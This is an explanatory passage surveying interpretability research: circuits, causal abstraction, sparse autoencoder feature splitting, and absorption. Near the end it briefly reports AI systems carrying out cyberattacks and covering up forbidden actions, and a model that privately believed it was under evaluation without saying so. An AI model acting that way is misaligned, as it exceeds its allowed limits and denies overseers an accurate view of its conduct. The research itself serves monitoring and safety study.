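Two kinds of head in the table also form a smaller circuit, which continues A B C A B with C. The later head in that circuit is usually called an *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it as a head that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the current one earlier and raises that token's score. This definition does not include the earlier head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the term for a kind of attention head in one paragraph and for a mechanism spanning two layers in the next.

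This shorthand is harmless for some purposes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three language models that were learning to predict artificial sequences from the prompt alone. The two smaller models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then did no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

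*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines a small network in which three previous-token heads feed several induction heads. Each of the three is enough by itself to bring at least one strong induction head above chance. The connections are many-to-many, with redundancy among both kinds of head. The arrangement of two roles stays constant, but different heads can fill each role, so "a pair of heads" isn't quite the right description of the circuit.

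The name-completion circuit contains this arrangement but uses it differently. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", the word that followed "John" the first time. Normally this would make "went" more likely as the next word. Here the heads' output instead gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. The arrangement is a clear case of a part that recurs across tasks, but knowing what a part does in one task may not tell you what it does in another.

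Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Merullo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues, as evidence that circuit-level algorithms stay fairly consistent across tasks, training and model sizes while the specific components change. Wang and colleagues' brief look at the larger GPT-2 medium fits this only loosely. A small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

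### Neurons as the nodes of a circuit

A circuit's size depends on what counts as a node. Heads are convenient nodes, but they may not be natural parts, since one attention computation can be spread over several of them. A circuit made only of heads also leaves out the MLPs. Researchers who wanted finer nodes mostly turned to SAE latents because they assumed a circuit of neurons would be too large and muddled to be useful.

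Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The main task was to make a verb agree with its subject. There were four types of sentence, for example:

- "The parents" should lead to "are" rather than "is".
- "The athlete that the managers" should lead to "like".
- "The athlete that the managers like" should lead to "does".
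- "The secretaries near the cars" should lead to "have".

For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to score every possible node by its effect on the choice of verb. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, set the rest to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. With $m$ as the correct verb's lead over the wrong one, and $\varnothing$ as the model with every node averaged out,

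$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This fraction is 1 for a perfect circuit. To test completeness, which is defined more simply here than in Wang and colleagues' work, the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their averages and left the rest of the model unchanged. The fraction should then be 0. They compared neurons and latents by how many nodes each needed to get close to these values.

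Two changes made neurons look much better than in earlier work. One was to use the neurons themselves instead of the MLP's output, which previous comparisons had used. The matrix $W_2$ has already mixed the neurons together in that output, and its coordinates are no more special than those of the residual stream. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other change was the scoring method. The standard one, integrated gradients, moves a node's activation in steps from its value on the opposite sentence to its real value, and averages the slope of the output along the way. It is slow and can be noisy in deep networks. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues then tried RelP, which freezes the nonlinear operations at their values for the given input, so that one backward pass through a linear approximation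 gives all the scores. With RelP, the difference in size disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at every token position. The final tests all used the original model, so the approximation affected only the choice of neurons.

Neurons also did well when the scoring used single sentences instead of matched pairs, which matters because most real behaviour doesn't come in pairs. Unlike SAE latents, neurons leave no reconstruction error and don't depend on a second round of training.

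In a second experiment, the researchers asked questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons in the chat version of the model had high scores. The researchers manually picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work on a different model, using cross-layer transcoders, had found matching categories. Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling any of the six groups except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of the 50 such questions tested, rescaling a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

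These results undermine the argument that neurons must be the wrong unit because their circuits are too big. They are weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that mainly responds to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The explanation also leaves out the other 234 high-scoring neurons. Connections are even harder to simplify. Among the top 1,000 neurons on the agreement task, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. Arora and colleagues say that people will need ways to cluster neurons, so the meaningful part may be a group.

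One could also train a model to have sparse circuits from the start, so that they are easier to find. Arora and colleagues cite *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) as an example. This may produce better parts, but it does not settle which parts an ordinary model has.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Researchers who agree on the kind of node and the tests might still find several circuits that pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list nearly every candidate. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

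They began by deleting every possible combination of parts and testing what remained. Of the resulting circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, but the same neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. That neuron computes OR if anything above 0.25 counts as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. The readings of later neurons must be consistent with that choice, but many combinations are. Consistent readings averaged about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

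Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. More than one algorithm computes XOR. For example, "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" give the same answers through different steps. To test a match, they swapped the value of a step between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

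The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

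Some of this comes from lenient rules, since a circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, even if the full network mainly used something else. Many of the 85 circuits presumably also overlap heavily. A test like Wang and colleagues' completeness test might rule some out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they held up under interventions on the full network. It is unclear what happens in large language models, which have far more parts but also use them for far more tasks.

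Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues suggest, more carefully, that researchers should say which explanations their experiments cannot tell apart and make claims only about what those explanations share. By that standard, there is only a weak case for calling a node a basic unit if it appears in one of 85 working circuits but is missing from another.

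### When any network matches any algorithm

The swapping test is part of a more general theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The variable need not correspond to particular neurons, because researchers can first apply a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They run the network on two inputs, swap the coordinates assigned to the variable, convert back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish.

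Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the order of the algorithm's steps.
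- The network gets the task right.

Any algorithm for the task then counts as an abstraction of the network. Roughly, since each activation identifies its input, a complicated enough $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. It can compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and then set the network to an activation that happens to give that answer, so $\phi$ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

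The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear $\phi$, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly as the model learned the task.

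Flexible maps also made it harder to say where a variable was. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference seemed to show where the computation happened, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that, in general, researchers cannot tell from agreement under interventions alone where a network represents each variable. They also have to assign separate parts of the network to separate variables.

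The obvious reply is to restrict the map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define what it means to implement an algorithm relative to a permitted class of maps, and note that a simple class often suffices. An earlier study of the same comparison task had found no match using sets of neurons, but rotating the coordinates of one layer was enough to reveal the expected variables. Geiger and colleagues also said in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a nonlinear representation. Some small networks do have such variables, though, so researchers who ban nonlinear maps could miss real variables. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps intuitively more believable but could not give a principled reason for preferring them.

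Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The flexible map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common, as one would expect of a lookup table. This suggests that researchers should at least require a match to hold on unfamiliar inputs.

Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, and adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose its value $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the value $n$ along another direction makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes $(g+n)/\sqrt2$ a single variable. If two singular sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, both have $n = -0.5$,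 then copying the woman's value of this variable into the man's sentence raises $n$ to 0.5 and makes the verb plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", though by construction it does not.

The researchers found the same effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. One might expect this model to have a variable for carrying the one, and with their map, they found a two-dimensional part of the activations that seemed to be this variable. Swapping in values from a sum that needs no carrying should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind worked well. But removing those two dimensions altogether only lowered accuracy to 98.8 percent, about as much as removing two random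 dimensions.

The ablation result is not conclusive, because other components can make up for an ablation, as the backup name movers did. So the researchers also checked where ordinary inputs lay in the two-dimensional space. When they studied real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the addition case, sums with and without carrying both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the answer changed only when an intervention pushed them out.

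## Larger dictionaries: features that keep splitting

Neurons and attention heads are part of the network's architecture, but researchers build dictionaries of latents and choose their size. If latents are basic units, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and enlarging it further should change nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is still one of the strongest cases for latents as units, but it also reported that its latents kept changing as the dictionary grew.

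*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. Before turning to dictionaries, the researchers tried to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a small example shows why. Suppose four situations are equally common, each calls for a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

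Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They wanted people to be able to describe when each latent was active, and they wanted its effect on the output to fit that description. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable. Many latents also recurred in a second transformer trained from different random weights. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features, but they thought this recurrence suggested that features exist beyond any single model.

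### One latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One was more active on letters and another on digits. The third was active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which Bricken and colleagues worked out only after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", the encoding of six spaces. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. The researchers called this *feature splitting*.

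The divisions matched differences in what the model predicts. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a digit token in base64 is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore raised the scores of digits much less than the letter latent did. The smallest dictionary also had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which raised the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary had a version of this latent for machine learning writing, which raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier".

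Small dictionaries contained latents that were active on every word starting with the token "P". This was puzzling because the model could get the same effect without its MLP. In larger dictionaries, the P latent split into many latents for P in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output, which explained why the model used MLP neurons.

Bricken and colleagues explained splitting by conjecturing that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would contain. In their account, these features form clusters with similar directions because they have similar effects on the model, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a single, broader latent. If this is right, the exact dictionary size isn't very important, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large one.

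But latents sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the splitting did not form a neat tree. Merging is hard to explain if larger dictionaries only add detail.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, directly tested the idea of true features. They called a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide further). They mainly studied eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, but also used two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

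To test completeness, they invented *SAE stitching*. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can move latents from one SAE to another and measure the error again:

1. Take a latent from the larger SAE and add it to the smaller one. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. The added latent is then a *reconstruction latent*.
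2. Testing every combination would take too long, so use the latent's direction as a shortcut. Compute its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). If the highest value is below a cut-off, treat the latent as novel. The cut-off was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
3. Add the novel latents.
4. Link each remaining latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that is above the cut-off. Swap each linked group as a whole, removing the old latents and inserting the new ones.

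Leask and colleagues used these steps to gradually turn the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536, and continued up to 12,288. Adding novel latents increased the number active at once, while swapping groups usually reduced it. Both steps reduced the error on average.

The 1,536-latent SAE had 657 novel latents, about 43 percent of its dictionary. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latent in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only around 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 otherwise. The larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary was missing some of the information, not just covering "make sure" with a vaguer latent, as it would if it were a complete but coarse summary. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error further, but it was still 1.14 at 98,304 latents,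 the largest size tested.

### Dividing Einstein

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. The sparsity penalty can cause this because a single "red cube" latent is sparser than separate latents for red and cube. In Leask and colleagues' version of that example, with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations is sparser than one with a latent for each of the six properties, but it contains no new information.

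If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to take those combinations apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on a network's activations. They trained it to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 *meta-latents*, with about four active for each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. A latent for rugby divided into sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland. A latent for the Android operating system included a meta-latent for Californian cities.

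As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It picked the right one 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from that SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests that latents in large dictionaries are partly combinations of latents in small ones.

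The division is only partial, because the meta-SAE explained just 55 percent of the variation in the directions. Most of the parts listed for "Einstein" would also fit Max Planck, so the unexplained remainder may contain much of what makes the latent specific to Einstein. Even a perfect division would not show that the network uses the parts.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible latents. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, and did not test very large dictionaries.

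### Changing only the random seed

Canonical units should also be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for their starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the directions each latent uses to read the activation, and once on the directions it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

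Two SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30 percent. Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs for the Pythia MLP, about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs the researchers trained.

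SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. Earlier studies had found more than 90 percent agreement on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and SAEs with the penalty. Agreement also rose with longer training. But it fell as the dictionary grew, which casts doubt on the idea that a large enough dictionary would settle on the true features.

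Many of the unmatched latents had clear descriptions, although on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable latents that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. In a study across several models and types of SAE, the latents that recurred accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The researchers also made artificial data in which some features occupied several dimensions. SAEs with different seeds could find the same small subspace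 in this data but divide it into different directions, so the individual latents were not reproducible even when the subspace was.

### Looking for atoms

The best evidence against endless splitting comes from Peng and colleagues, whose theorem about the uniqueness of a dictionary assumed that atomic features exist. They also worked out what should happen if atomic features exist but the SAE is too small to hold them all. If a suitable number of latents are active per input, the SAE should recover the most common atomic features, and a larger SAE should recover those and add rarer ones. A broad latent that splits should eventually reappear, because a large enough dictionary has room for both the broad category and its members.

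They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match at every larger size. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding important directions, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15 percent. They also examined three hierarchies, including geography and biological species. The SAEs recovered broad and narrow categories best at the two largest sizes, and some broad categories did disappear at medium sizes and then return.

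These results do not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2 percent of a dictionary of 131,072. A core of common latents could persist at every size while most of the rest varied with the seed. Embedding models may also differ from the middle layers of a chatbot. Still, the return of lost categories is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries only become more specific.

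Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, start from a definition instead. A set of directions counts as the *atoms* of a collection of activations if it can rebuild every activation, uses only a few directions at a time, and contains directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Deciding what counts as perpendicular is harder than it sounds. Someone could stretch the space of final activations, adjust the output weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. The angles between directions would change, so the model's behaviour does not determine them. (A cosine cut-off of 0.7 has the same weakness.) The definition therefore uses a product that depends on the atoms themselves. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, then

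$$\langle d_i, d_j\rangle = d_i^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}d_j$$

and this should be close to zero for any two different atoms.

The researchers scored possible units on stability and on faithfulness, which is the share of variation in the activations that the units explain. Neurons scored 100 percent for faithfulness but 0.5 percent for stability. Commonly used features scored 48.8 percent for faithfulness and 68.2 percent for stability. The researchers then made the dictionary large enough for the amount of data and found sets of units that scored above 99 percent on both measures in three language models.

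This result is impressive but does not settle the argument. "Stability" here measures whether units and their combinations can be told apart, not whether a new seed would produce the same units. Atoms are also specific to a particular collection of activations, and a larger collection needs a larger dictionary. Neither score tests whether the network uses the atoms.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary should be a set of *atomic interpretable units*, which let people explain a network in terms they understand. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one, with no unused latents and only a few active at once. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must leave some concepts out or mix them together, while one with more will have some unused or redundant latents.

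The right size therefore depends on the list of concepts, and someone has to choose how detailed that list is. "Einstein" is one concept in a list of people, but several in a list of professions and nationalities. Zhang and Wang accept this and define a unit as atomic only within the explanation the researcher has chosen.

They also found that the latents that contributed most tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, a problem that choosing the right dictionary size might not solve. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and for over 30 percent in some SAEs. An average score that counts every latent equally can hide this problem.

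### The shortest total description

Instead of starting with a list of concepts, researchers could choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the data, including the cost of writing down the dictionary itself. The total length in bits is

$$L = L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_x L(\text{active latents for } x) + \sum_x L(\text{error on } x)$$

This differs from Peng and colleagues' "description length", which counts only the latents needed for a single input. Under the total measure, an extra latent is worthwhile only if it saves more bits across the data than it takes to describe the latent itself.

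Leask and colleagues' example can illustrate this. Suppose there are 1,000 images of objects, with three colours and three shapes, all at full strength. Suppose also that every dictionary reconstructs the images perfectly and that writing down a direction takes 80 bits. Choosing one item from a list of $m$ takes $\log_2 m$ bits.

| Dictionary | Bits for the directions | Bits for the images | Total |
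|---|---|---|---|
| 6 properties, choosing twice from the full list | 480 | 5,170 | 5,650 |
| 6 properties, choosing one colour and one shape | 480 | 3,170 | 3,650 |
| 9 combinations | 720 | 3,170 | 3,890 |
| 1,000 separate images | 80,000 | 9,966 | 89,966 |

The last row shows why this measure discourages endless splitting. But the choice between properties and combinations depends on the code. If the code picks two latents from all six, each image takes $2\log_2 6 \approx 5.17$ bits, and the combinations score better. If the code uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape, each image takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits, and the properties score better. However, a researcher can write the second code only if they already know that the latents form two groups.

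The amount of data also matters. With ten properties of three values each, there would be 30 property latents but 59,049 combinations. Even with the less efficient code, the properties would give the shorter total until there were about 142,000 images. Beyond that, the combinations would, because the bits saved on each image would add up to more than the extra bits needed to describe the larger dictionary. SAEs are often trained on billions of activations, so this measure could favour very many combinations unless the code takes account of structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure of how well their SAE was working, including an information-based one, and found nothing satisfactory.

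### Choosing a size for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. One latent is enough for a filter that detects base64. A researcher needs the separate digit latent to explain why the model predicts a letter after a digit, and the third latent to find base64 strings that contain readable text. Bricken and colleagues similarly used small dictionaries to see broad categories of behaviour and larger ones to investigate the details. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as one useful way to divide the space of activations.

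This view explains why both one and three base64 latents can be reasonable. But changing the dictionary size can also cause flaws, such as latents that have unexpected gaps or mix concepts that often occur together. A badly chosen size can also produce latents that are misleading for the researcher's purpose.

Some purposes also require a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose point out that researchers once hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check claims such as "a model will never lie". If an SAE can miss "make sure", then finding no latent for deception is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Choosing the dictionary size to suit the purpose cannot fix this, because no known size guarantees a complete list.

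### Two laboratories change course

Two of the laboratories that did most to pursue complete accounts of neural networks have since made them a lower priority. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to *pragmatic interpretability*, which meant working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress empirically. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the modular addition network and on Leask and colleagues' study, was a co-author.

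Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's main goal had been to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

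Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. These are good reasons to work on monitoring, but they are not evidence that basic units don't exist, because a laboratory could believe in true features and still decide it cannot wait for a complete list.

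One newer method avoids fixed dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description can be as general as "a scientist" or as specific as "Einstein", so nobody has to choose a dictionary size in advance. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. However, training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

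Researchers have also regained interest in neurons, whose number is fixed by the network's design. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the vision model with the famous cat-and-car neuron, but 99 to 100 percent were in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary design improvements. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggest that around 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi considers the work important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90 percent directly with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent. The count also depends on how broad a job can be before it counts as two,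 since a neuron's "one main job" can include small related offshoots.

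## First-letter features: dictionaries that are too wide or too narrow

It is hard to say whether one latent for base64 is better than three, because nobody has an independent list of the features the model uses. Latents for spelling are easier to judge, because every English word has one first letter. If a latent seems to detect words starting with S, researchers can test it on many such words and count the mistakes.

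Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this mainly with Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a line like "dog has the first letter:", for which the correct completion is "D". For each letter they trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that produces a yes-or-no output from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The weights of the probe for S give a direction for "starts with S".

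They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, for latents that also detected first letters. The dictionaries they used had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each letter had one or a few latents that clearly aligned with its probe, but no SAE classified the words as well as the probes did.

### Why the S latent misses "short"

In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the right words and few wrong ones. Yet the latent was inactive on "short", a word that the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, was active instead.

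The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To check whether the model used this, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell compared with the average of the other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had a much larger effect than any other latent. When they removed the S component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the model got the letter S from that component, not from anything else the latent represents about the word.

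This is called *feature absorption*. A specific latent takes over part of a general latent's direction, and the general latent becomes inactive on the specific cases. It is worse than ordinary feature splitting because it is harder to notice. In another SAE, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, which is easy to see and might be useful. Someone looking at latent 6510 would have no reason to expect it to be inactive on "short".

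### What the sparsity penalty saves

Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Ignoring everything else, the activation for "short" is $s + w$, and the activation for any other S word is $s$. Absorption can happen to any degree $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Direction it reads | Direction it adds |
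|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s - \delta w$ | $s$ |
| "Short" | $w$ | $w + \delta s$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent handles its own feature. For an S word other than "short", the S latent has strength 1, the other has strength 0, and the reconstruction is $s$, as it should be. For "short", the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$$

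This is also perfect, whatever the value of $\delta$. But the strengths now add up to $2 - \delta$. If "short" has probability $p_{\text{short}}$ and the other S words have probability $p_{\text{other}}$, the average penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big[\,p_{\text{short}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}}\,\big]$$

With probabilities of 5 and 20 percent, the penalty falls from $0.30\lambda$ without absorption to $0.25\lambda$ with full absorption. Training therefore favours making the S latent inactive on "short", since this lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy.

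The calculation allows the direction $w + \delta s$ to be longer than 1. If the SAE must keep its directions at length 1, the penalty for "short" under full absorption is $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, the same as for the "red cube" latent and still less than $2\lambda$. Training also favors absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active latents, because absorption leaves room for another latent to be active. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption in a small artificial example with this type of SAE too.

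Absorption occurs because one feature implies the other. When the researchers trained an SAE on four artificial features that occurred independently, it recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, absorption appeared. Even when the specific feature occurred with the general one only 95 percent of the time, the general latent's activation fell to 0.67 when both were present.

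### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified its first letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent, pointing partly along the probe direction, had by far the largest ablation effect. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed.

Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some they had trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose as dictionaries became wider and as fewer latents were active at once, and it varied a lot from letter to letter. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later measured a high rate, 0.49, for a standard type of SAE with an average of 40 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

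The original measure probably underestimates absorption. It leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect. Newer benchmarks, such as the one in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), also count partial absorption.

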